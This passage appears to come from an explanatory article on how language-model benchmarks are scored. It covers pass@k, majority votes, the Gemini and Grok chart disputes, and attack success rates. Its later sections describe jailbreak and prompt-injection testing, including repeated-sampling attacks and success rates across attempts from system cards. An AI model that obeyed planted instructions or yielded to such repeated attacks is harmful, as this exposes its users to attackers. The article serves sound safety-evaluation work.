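They propose a different measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of tasks that a single attempt solves with probability at least τ. In the worked example, the base model's Cover@τ is 100% for τ up to 0.02 and zero above that, while the trained model's is 70% for τ up to 0.8.

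Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds τ, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). All thresholds count equally at k = 1, but at k = 1,024 about 95% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.3%. Pass@1024 is therefore roughly the share of tasks that a model can solve at least a few times in a thousand attempts.

They tested trained models on five kinds of problem that differed somewhat from the training problems. The base model solved 14.9% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, and 1.1% at least four fifths of the time. After training with GRPO, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. The base model could solve a broad range of these problems given enough attempts, but its success rate on most of them was very low.

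The score still depends on the choice of τ, although plotting the whole curve lets readers choose it themselves. The threshold also has to be above the success rate of random guessing. With 30 equally likely answers, guessing succeeds 3.3% of the time and would get full marks at τ = 0.025.

### Counting only sound reasoning

Another remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) define a metric for this, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The estimator is the same as before, but c counts only attempts where both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

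Wen and colleagues compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with a version trained by the RLVR method DAPO. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes passed it, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The effect was weak on MATH-500 and AMC23, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model could already solve or recall the easier problems, and that Minerva's physics questions were too different from the training data.

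There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model check the reasoning in each one several times. They reported results under three rules, which accepted a solution if the model approved it at least once, in a majority of checks, or every time. They also reviewed some of the hardest judgments themselves.

Even so, small error rates matter when one success in 1,024 attempts is enough. If the base model reaches a correct answer by bad reasoning 100 times, and the judge independently approves 2% of bad solutions, the problem has an 87% chance of counting as soundly solved, which would inflate the base model's score. The judge could also lower that score by rejecting the only correct solution to a problem. The AIME results support the view that RLVR improves reasoning on hard problems, but they come from one pair of models and a fallible judge.

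### How firm the crossovers are

A visible crossing can also be noise or a side effect of the test settings. The estimates at k = 100 and k = 101 reuse the same attempts, so separate error bars at each point cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, asks for simultaneous evidence that the trained model leads at some k and trails at a larger one. Of nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one met this standard, narrowly, and none did after a correction for the number of tests. The unconfirmed crossovers may still be real.

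The limit on answer length also affected whether the curves crossed. A model that runs out of space before giving an answer fails the attempt, and the base models in Yang's tests ran out more often. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out on 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its trained version, and the curves did not cross. On the same 1,000 problems, the curves visibly crossed at 16,000 tokens, but the crossover was statistically supported only at 32,000.

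Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 competition problems chosen to avoid overlap with training data, using the 32,000-token limit. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model somewhere between about k = 11 and k = 63. The results did not show that the two models with 7 billion parameters fell behind at any k up to 128. Yang also trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model in four ways with GRPO and tested the four versions on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model near k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096.

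Some crossovers are real, and Yang traced them to individual problems. Before training, one model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Most of the hard problems that the base model could occasionally solve became easier, but 2–3% dropped to zero successes. On those, the trained model nearly always finished its answer and gave the same wrong one repeatedly. It still failed to recover on most of them when Yang gave it up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to start from.

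*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar spread in success rates when small models learned from worked solutions. More problems moved towards certain success or certain failure, so pass@1 rose while pass@k fell. Averaging the parameters of an early and a late version of the model improved pass@1 and recovered almost all of the lost pass@k, so higher accuracy doesn't have to come with narrower coverage.

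### Tasks on which training widens coverage

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for agents that use a search tool. Some questions need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that director's nationality. An agent allowed only one search per attempt cannot do this, however many attempts it gets. The paper therefore uses PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use the tool up to T times.

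On 100 questions of this kind, with T = 5, the base model scored slightly higher at k = 1 (0.363 against 0.335). The trained model overtook it near k = 4 and led 0.81 to 0.77 at k = 64. On mathematics problems without tools, each model solved 84 of 100. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do when a task requires several dependent steps.

The lead at k = 64 comes from five questions gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The study describes the gained questions as beyond the base model at any number of attempts, but the evidence is that the base model failed 64 times on each. A model with a 4% success rate on a question would fail 64 times in a row about 7% of the time. The result is a reason to test agents separately from mathematics models, but it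 comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and is far from settling what reinforcement learning adds.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran a broader test. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model once on mathematics and once on mathematics plus programming, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on mathematics only. They tested each on six benchmarks with 1,024 attempts per problem, which gives 18 comparisons with a base model. Counting the leads in their published scores shows how much the answer depends on k:

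| Attempts k | Comparisons in which the trained model leads (of 18) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 |
| 4 | 17 |
| 16 | 15 |
| 64 | 15 |
| 256 | 11 |
| 1,024 | 7 |

Whether coverage rose or fell at k = 1,024 also varied with the base model, the training data and the benchmark. Mathematics training raised Qwen's coverage of AIME 2025 from 23 to 25 problems out of 30 and lowered Gemma's from 20 to 18. On CodeContests, a programming benchmark, Qwen's coverage rose slightly after mathematics training and fell when the training included programming. On BoxNet, a set of planning puzzles, coverage rose in all three comparisons. Gemma's went from 16% to 30% even though its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

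Some of these differences are very small. After mathematics training, Qwen lost two problems on AIME 2024 and gained two on AIME 2025, and in three of those four cases the successful model solved the problem only one to three times in 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues report p = 0.5 for each change, so neither is evidence of a real shift. Two of the 11 losses are on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where Qwen's base model scored 100% at k = 1,024. Each question has four options, so random guessing would almost certainly produce the same score in that many attempts, and the result is almost no evidence of scientific ability.

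Other differences are far too large to be luck. On one BoxNet puzzle, Gemma's base model failed all 1,024 attempts, but the trained version succeeded in 749. On one programming problem, Qwen's base model succeeded in 375 attempts. After training on mathematics and programming, it succeeded in none, because every program it wrote was too slow.

### What belongs to the models and what to k

Yue and colleagues were right that RLVR often concentrates a model's attempts on fewer approaches, and that this can make it fail problems it used to solve. A fall from 375 successes to none is a change in the model under those test conditions, and it is visible in the per-task success rate without any choice of k. The same is true of the 2–3% of problems on which Yang's trained models became stuck.

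Whether the base model appears to have the wider boundary depends on the largest k tested. In the data from Cheng and colleagues, training nearly always helps at k = 4 and usually hurts at k = 1,024. Published studies differ this much in the largest k they use. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) measures "the expansion of a model's reasoning capability" with k no larger than 8, while Yang's curves run to 4,096.

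Taking k to infinity would not reveal a natural boundary either. If a model has some chance of solving each task, its pass@k approaches 1 as k grows, as in the worked example with a success rate of 0.001. However, many real tests, including those by Yue and colleagues, discard the least likely tokens at each step. Some answers then have exactly zero chance, but that limit comes partly from the sampling settings.

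A total can also hide individual gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems were no longer solved within 256 attempts, so overall pass@256 showed only the net loss. A list of problems gained and lost would have shown more directly whether training added new abilities.

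Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, gives a mathematical argument for the stronger claim. In Liu's model, training shifts probability among a fixed set of solution strategies. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any change that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. If the base model's hardest problems also depend entirely on strategies that do worse than average overall, the pass@k curves must cross; otherwise they need not.

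Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot expand the range of problems a model can solve. Liu's theorem explains how a loss can happen, but it assumes that training changes neither the list of strategies nor how well each one works. This excludes the main ways training could add something, which are learning a new strategy and getting better at carrying out an old one.

Part of the remaining dispute is about the word "new". Yue and colleagues treat the reweighting of existing solutions as evidence that training adds no new reasoning. Zhai and colleagues find that their agent's training also worked by reweighting, but say it taught new capabilities. Pass@k results are compatible with both descriptions. Gemma's base model failed the BoxNet puzzle 1,024 times, which puts the 95% upper bound on its success rate at about 0.29%, so it may have had a tiny chance of solving it. For anyone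 who needs the puzzle solved, a rise from such a low rate to 73% is a new ability, even if the model was only using a strategy it already had.

A rare success has predictive value for a safety evaluator, because if a model completes a dangerous task once in 256 attempts, further training might make that success routine. Yue and colleagues used the base model's pass@256 as a rough upper bound on how well training could make it perform in one attempt, and found that the trained models were still more than 40 points short. The BoxNet puzzle is a reason not to treat the bound as firm, since the base model scored zero on it even after 1,024 attempts.

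## Majority votes and consistency across attempts

Pass@k gives a model credit for a correct answer even if nobody could tell it from the wrong ones. As Dang and colleagues point out, it equals the score of a system with a perfect checker, which always picks out a correct answer if any of the k attempts contains one. Most users have no such checker, but a majority vote is a simple substitute. It works when a program can check whether two answers are the same, as with numbers or multiple-choice letters, but it can't be applied directly to essays.

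### What a vote magnifies

Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time. In the first case its errors are scattered over six wrong answers, each of which comes up 10% of the time. In the second, one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time and three others 5% each. If a random draw settles ties, the chances of a correct result are:

| Attempts k | Vote, scattered errors | Vote, one common error | pass@k in both cases |
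|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.9997 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The mean, pass@k and the all-k rate are the same in both cases, because they depend only on how often the model is right. A majority vote also depends on how the model's errors are spread across different wrong answers. The common wrong answer is only five percentage points more frequent than the right one, so it takes about a thousand attempts before the vote is nearly always wrong.

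With enough attempts, a vote marks a question correct if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, and incorrect otherwise. A model that answers a question correctly in 20% of attempts therefore gets full marks for it if no wrong answer reaches 20%, while a model that is right in 49% of attempts gets nothing if the rest all give the same wrong answer.

More votes can therefore lower a score. On a test with equal numbers of the two kinds of question, accuracy would rise from 40% with one attempt to 67% with 64, then fall to 52% with 1,024. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments that found such a rise and fall. It also proves that voting can keep failing with any number of samples, even if a perfect judge of quality weights the votes, because a mediocre answer can win if it is common enough. The paper's alternative method discards rare answers,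 then has a separate scoring model choose among the rest. On mathematics problems, this method beat both plain voting and plain selection by score.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

Google announced its Gemini models in December 2023. *Introducing Gemini*, by Pichai and Hassabis, presented the largest, Gemini Ultra, as the first model to outperform human experts on the MMLU exam, with a score of 90.0%. On its product page, Google compared this score with 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Google warned in a footnote that the evaluations of earlier models "use different prompting techniques".

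GPT-4's 86.4% was a five-shot score, meaning the prompt included five sample questions with answers. Gemini's 90.0% came from an unusual kind of vote, described in the models' technical report, *Gemini* (2023). The model writes out its reasoning and an answer 32 times for each question. If agreement on the most common answer passes a threshold, that answer counts. If not, the system discards all 32 and uses the "greedy" answer, the one the model rates most likely when it writes no reasoning first. Google's researchers chose the threshold for each model using a separate set of questions.

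The appendix and the main results table of *Gemini* together give scores for both models under four rules:

| Rule | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 |
| Greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 |
| Plain vote over 32 attempts | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4 |
| Vote with greedy fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% | Gemini Ultra |

Gemini Ultra beats GPT-4 and the human experts only under the last rule. The 32 attempts alone added one point to its greedy score. The fallback added another five points to Gemini Ultra's score but almost nothing to GPT-4's.

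The fallback could add five points only if Gemini's greedy answers were right much more often than its majority votes on the questions where its attempts disagreed. That is a real difference between the two models, but a strange reason to call one more knowledgeable. When the attempts disagreed, presumably on the harder questions, the method discarded the reasoning and used the model's first impression. This fits badly with the announcement, in which Hassabis credited the new method with letting Gemini "think more carefully before answering difficult questions" instead of relying on its first impression.

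The Decoder pointed out at the launch that Gemini led GPT-4 under only one of the two prompting methods in the main table. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It’s Better Than GPT-4?*, Google's Jeff Dean replied to critics that the technical report did compare the models under the same method, with Gemini at 90.04% and GPT-4 at 87.29% when each had 32 attempts. This is true, but the same table also compares both models under five-shot prompting, where GPT-4 scores higher. Using the same method for both models removes one source of unfairness, but it doesn't settle which method matters.

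Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, responded with a more elaborate procedure for GPT-4. *Steering at the Frontier* reports that GPT-4's score rose from 86.4% to 89.1% with a prompting method that combines five calls to the model, and to 89.56% with 20 calls. A version with 31 calls, which also used simpler prompts and a step for choosing between the results, reached 90.10%, just ahead of Gemini Ultra. The procedure raised GPT-4's score by 3.7 points, more than the 2.75 points that separated the two models in Dean's comparison. Microsoft credited the record to GPT-4 "steered" by its method, rather than to GPT-4 alone.

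The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, have a similar mismatch. In its table, *Gemini* reports 94.4% for Gemini Ultra from a vote over 32 attempts, and 92.0% for GPT-4 from fine-tuning and a five-shot prompt. But *Gemini* states in its text that the previous best of 92% used the same technique as Gemini Ultra. Microsoft later reported 95.27% for GPT-4 with no examples in the prompt.

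### The Grok 3 chart

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, a week after that year's AIME mathematics competition. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that the reasoning version scored 93.3% on the new problems, and labelled the score cons@64, meaning a majority vote over 64 attempts. Some press coverage left out the label. Beebom's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 3; Reasoning Model Beats o3-mini and DeepSeek R1* said simply that Grok 3 did much better than its competitors on the exam.

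Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the scores under both rules:

| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini-high | 86.6% | missing from xAI's chart |

On single attempts, OpenAI's model beat both of xAI's. The chart doesn't show which company would win if all three models were scored by majority vote. xAI's smaller model scored higher than its larger one on single attempts but lower by majority vote.

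If the scores cover all 30 problems, Grok 3's 93.3% means that the right answer won the vote on about 28 of them. But its average of 77.3% over the whole exam means that its individual attempts were right at most 83% of the time on those 28. The majority-vote score doesn't count those errors. o3-mini-high's 86.6% is about 26 problems, so even the lead that xAI claimed was only two problems.

An OpenAI employee complained that xAI had left out o3-mini-high's majority-vote score. LatestLY reported that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin called the accusations "completely wrong" and replied, "We just used the same method you guys used." OpenAI had also mixed single-attempt and majority-vote scores in a chart of its own, but according to Data Phoenix, it did so to show that o3-mini-high's single-attempt score beat even the older o1's majority-vote score.

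If a vote usually helps, giving it only to the older model makes the newer model's win more convincing. xAI gave the vote to the model it was promoting, so the chart could not show whether the lead came from the model or from the 63 extra attempts. OpenAI's argument depends on the vote having helped o1, since a vote lowers the score on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong.

By August 2026, xAI was presenting its rivals' scores more generously. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* describes the table published with Grok 4.6, in which competitors had the top score on seven of ten benchmarks. According to a footnote, other companies' scores were "the best of self-reported or publicly available results". This is also a best-of-several rule, applied to published scores instead of attempts. It favors rivals, but doesn't guarantee that two scores on the same benchmark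 came from the same number of attempts.

### When every attempt must succeed

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed the all-k rate, under the name pass^k, in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. The agent must follow a shop's or an airline's rules, look up and change records, and talk with a customer played by another language model. A program scores the agent by checking whether the resulting database is correct.

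If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the unbiased estimate of its all-k rate on that task is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its all-8 rate was about 25%.

An agent with a 61% chance of solving each task would have an all-8 rate of only 0.61^8, or 2%, while one that always solved 61% of the tasks and never solved the others would have a rate of 61%. GPT-4o was in between. It solved some tasks dependably, but its results on others varied. Some of the variation may have come from the simulated customer, who did not say exactly the same things each time.

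The 25% is the chance that eight attempts at the same randomly chosen task all succeed. It is easy to misread as the chance that eight customers in a row get good service. If each customer brings a task drawn at random, that chance is the mean to the eighth power, or 2%. The all-8 rate is therefore too high an estimate for a business with varied requests.

The all-k rate also shows that two models trained with reinforcement learning in 2026 were still unreliable on problems they had learned to solve much more often. Gemma learned to solve the BoxNet puzzle in 73% of attempts, but its all-8 rate was only 8%. Yang's model learned to solve the AIME problem in 105 of 128 attempts, which gives an all-8 rate of about 20%.

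As with pass@k, there is no natural choice of k. An agent with a 99% success rate on a task has an all-8 rate of 92% and an all-100 rate of 37%. With unlimited attempts, only tasks with no chance of failure would count. An evaluator who wants to call an agent "reliable" has to say how many successes in a row the job requires.

### Voting as part of the product

A reasonable defence of a voting score is that customers buy answers, however many attempts a company makes to produce each one. If a service runs a model 64 times and returns the most common answer, the voting score is that service's one-shot rate, and reporting Grok 3's single-attempt score of 77.3% instead would understate what customers get.

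A majority-vote score describes the whole system, including how much computation it uses. The claim should be that Grok 3 scores 93.3% when it attempts each problem 64 times and votes, which takes roughly 64 times the computation of a single attempt. Another model using as much computation might do better. People also have to be able to use the system. Google had not yet released Gemini Ultra when it published the model's 90.0% score, and The Algorithmic Bridge remarked that nobody could know what the 32-attempt score meant for users until they could test the model.

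xAI separated the two more clearly with its next model. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported scores on that exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, of 25.4% for Grok 4 alone, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents work on the same question. Because the multi-agent version has its own name and score, readers can see that it added about six points to what the model achieved with tools.

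Two models given the same number of attempts may still use different amounts of computing, because one may write far more than the other before it answers. For this reason, some participants in the Grok 3 dispute argued that no comparison was really fair unless it reported the computing budget. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, lists the cost per task next to each system's score. In one comparison of reasoning systems, it found no overall winner. It recommended OpenAI's o3 to people who needed the highest accuracy and could accept the cost and delay, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to those who wanted to balance accuracy and cost.

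A vote can also make a system more consistent, since chance differences between attempts partly cancel out. In the example with scattered errors, eight single attempts would all be right less than 0.1% of the time, but eight separate votes of 64 attempts each (512 attempts in total) would all be right more than 99% of the time. With one common error, large votes make the system consistently wrong, so a customer who repeats the question to check the answer will usually get the same wrong answer.

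Safety evaluators need to test the system that people will use. If a model gets one step of a dangerous procedure right 40% of the time and its wrong answers vary widely, a user who can't check the answer can raise that to 88% by asking 16 times and taking the most common reply. The 40% rate correctly describes a single attempt, but it understates what that user can do.

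## Attack success rates and the number of attempts allowed

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and testers try to get past the refusals with attacks known as jailbreaks. The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues point out that ASR is normally the share of goals an attacker reaches, although its name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. A goal is one harmful request, such as a request for help with a phishing site. Testers may attack each goal once or several hundred times, so they have to decide what counts as reaching it.

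Many attack evaluations count a goal as reached if any attempt succeeds. This is the pass@k rule applied to the attacker's successes instead of the model's, and the success rate rises with the number of attempts in the same way. An attack with a 1% chance of working on a request has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of working at least once in 392 independent attempts, and a paper could report either number as the attack success rate.

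### What has to match before two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the attack success rate (ASR) that testers publish from the quantity they want to know, the estimand. Defining the estimand requires a threat model and an aggregation rule. The threat model specifies what counts as a harmful response, the distribution of requests an attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows about the model. The aggregation rule specifies how attempts are counted, such as one attempt per request or any success in 50. The estimand is then the probability that the attacker succeeds on a randomly drawn request. Testers estimate it with an ASR, using a judge in place of the definition of harm and a list of test requests in place of the distribution.

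Comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) is sound if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR is a good estimate of its own quantity (measurement validity).

The paper's example of incoherence is a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be useless. Comparing the success rates of attacks that were allowed different numbers of attempts is the same kind of mistake, and even a perfect judge would not correct it.

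### 392 attempts against one

The figure of 392 attempts comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. They reported a success rate of 0.89 on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, compared with 0.31 for GCG, an established attack, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

For each request, Generation Exploitation drew eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the attack succeeded if a separate judge accepted it. GCG spent 500 steps refining its prompt for each request but then drew only one response. In their own tests with 49 responses per request, Chouldechova and colleagues found that choosing one response with the scoring model gave only a modestly lower success rate than counting a success if any of the responses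 succeeded. The 0.89 is therefore probably close to a best-of-392 score.

If every request were equally easy, a 0.56% chance of success per response would produce a success rate of 0.89 over 392 responses. Generation Exploitation could therefore be much weaker than GCG on each attempt and still match the published figures, so they can't show which attack is stronger. The paper suggests a fairer test would give GCG credit for any success among 392 of the 500 prompts it builds along the way.

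### A steady average and a rising score

Huang and colleagues also claimed that some sampling settings make a model more vulnerable. To test this, Chouldechova and colleagues gave the same 100 harmful requests to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models and collected 49 responses per request from each model under each of the 49 settings. With about 240,000 responses per model, they could score each setting under both rules.

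The one-shot success rate stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as sampling became more random. On individual requests, more randomness lowered the chance of success in many cases and raised it in others from practically zero to slightly above zero. These changes roughly cancelled out in the mean, but a small chance on each attempt gives an attacker a much larger chance of at least one success in 49.

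Suppose that under a cautious setting, 20 requests in 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do. Under a more random setting, the 20 succeed 80% of the time and the 80 succeed 5% of the time. The one-shot rate is 20% under both settings, but over 49 attempts the any-success rate is 20% under the cautious setting and 94% under the random one.

So "Llama 2 is more vulnerable at high temperatures" is true for someone who asks 49 times but not for someone who asks once. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the settings raise the success rate only in combination with many samples and the any-success rule. That is a fair reply to the claim about single attempts, but the per-request rates do change, and here taking the mean hides the change.

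### How far plain repetition gets

Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They counted a jailbreak as successful on a request if any of about 50 attempts worked. For the baseline, they sent each request once, unaltered, so each jailbreak had about 50 times as many chances to succeed.

Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline the same advantage by sending the study's 160 unaltered requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, one of the safest in the study, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had reported a baseline of 31% for this model with a single response per request, and 88%, give or take 4 points, for their best jailbreak. Most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%.

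The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is not very informative. But repeating requests at a high temperature could account for most of the difference between "no jailbreak" and "the best jailbreak". It also changes how safe the model looks, since 31% and 83% are both attack success rates for the same model on the same unaltered requests.

Sophisticated attacks may still be useful. An attack that worked 88% of the time on its first attempt would be far stronger than plain repetition, but a score that counts any success in 50 attempts cannot show that difference. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who scores a new attack this way show that it beats repeated sampling of the unaltered request.

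Readers often can't tell which rule a paper used. Chu and colleagues call their score "Top-1" and count an attack as successful on a request if any variant of it works. The paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer attack uses the same label for the success rate of its single best template across all requests. If each of ten templates worked on a different tenth of the requests, "Top-1" would be 100% by Chu's definition and 10% by GPTFuzzer's. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions were frequently ambiguous and that the released code often left out the calculation. Nobody can recalculate the rates later unless the original testers logged their results in fine detail.

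### Judges can produce the same false gap

Two systems can also appear to differ even when testers attack both in the same way and equally often. As noted earlier, a judge with 80% accuracy on each system can produce measured rates of 0.46 and 0.60 when both true rates are 0.5. Results from real judges have differed by more than this. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which a rule-based judge put one attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

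Evaluators can correct for a judge's errors by measuring them separately for each model and each attack, then adjusting the attack success rates where the errors differ. Matching the number of attempts does not correct these errors.

Like pass@k, the any-success rule magnifies a judge's errors. If a model always refuses but the judge has an independent 1% chance of mistaking each refusal for compliance, the model will seem to comply with about 40% of requests when each gets 50 attempts.

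The list of requests can be faulty too. One of the 160 requests in Chu's study asks how adult content creators manage their online presence, a question no reasonable policy would forbid a model to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests under "Political Activities" would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven and would not break it in two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe, however many attempts the attack took.

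### Attempt counts in the system cards of 2026

Developers report their tests of a new model in a system card. Recent cards emphasize prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The security firm Gray Swan built a benchmark for this with UK AISI, its American counterpart (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) and several developers. The benchmark measures the probability that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

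Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. Attacks therefore succeeded against Sol roughly 15 times as often with one attempt and 10 times as often with 15 attempts. The size of the gap depends on the number of attempts, but Opus 5 resisted these attacks better in both cases.

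Evaluators could not have calculated the 20.0% from the 3.1%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would have succeeded 38% of the time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded against an earlier model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Equal, independent chances would have given 99% at 100 attempts. Attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others, so evaluators have to measure the rate at each number of attempts.

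Two attack success rates may not be comparable even when both state the number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, puts the 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 at 4.8%, more than double July's 2.0%. Between the two, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The September tests also ran with classifiers that pass some requests to an older model. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, both the distribution of attacks and the system under test had changed.

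Both cards also report tests in which an attacker makes a fixed number of attempts at each scenario. For these, Anthropic gives the share of all attempts that succeeded, which is the one-shot rate, and the number of scenarios with at least one success, which is the any-success rate. The following pairs of results are for models that reason before they act:

| Test and attempts per scenario | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
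|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 (September) | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Browser use, 10 (July) | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 |
| Coding with probes, 200 (September) | Fable 5.1 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| Computer use, 200 (September) | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |

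In the first coding test, which used a new and stronger attacker, attempts against Opus 5 succeeded almost five times as often as attempts against Sonnet 5. But an attacker with 200 attempts would break nearly every scenario with either model.

The browser results follow a similar pattern at much lower rates. Attacks succeeded about 48 times across 11 scenarios on Opus 5 and about 12 times across 9 scenarios on Sonnet 5. In the scenarios where an attack worked at least once, it succeeded on more than 40% of attempts against Opus 5 and a little over 10% against Sonnet 5. This difference matters a great deal if an agent will face the attack once, but much less if the attacker can try ten times.

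The probes in the second coding test are an extra safeguard that scans material before the agent acts on it. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's 12.80% as the lowest rate of any model with safeguards enabled. That is correct for single attempts, but the attacker broke one fewer scenario with Sonnet 5. A difference of one scenario in 40 is too small to show that Sonnet 5 is safer, but it does mean that "the most robust" should be qualified with "per attempt" when describing Fable 5.1's result on this test.

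The order also flips in the computer-use test. Each model faced 2,800 attempts, and the attacker succeeded twice against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5. But the successes against Fable 5.1 were spread over two scenarios, while those against Opus 5 were all in one. Anthropic says the difference in success rates is indistinguishable from noise.

The model named in the "Model" column may not be the one that produced every response. In the coding test without probes, Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 56.87%, but a classifier had passed about 64% of its requests to the older Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so all the successes were on responses from Opus 4.8. The 56.87% therefore describes the product with its classifiers switched on. Measuring Fable 5.1 alone would require a different test, because the classifier may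 have kept the most dangerous attacks away from it.

### Other developers and other budgets

VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic's showed how prompt-injection success rates rose over several attempts. OpenAI gave a single score.

OpenAI's figures from August are averages over attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists them as 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Luna the most robust of the three. In Anthropic's July card, the attack success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, which makes Luna the least robust. The two sets of tests also used different attacks, so only one-shot and any-success rates from the same runs could show whether the number of attempts explains the reversal.

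In some evaluations, attackers choose how many times to try. Dziemian (2026) describes a prompt-injection competition, designed with UK AISI, CAISI and several developers, in which 464 people made over 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The published success rates are calculated over all attempts, so an attacker who fails 49 times and then gets through contributes a success rate of 2%, even though the attack ended in a breach. Persistent attackers can therefore make a model look safer by this measure.

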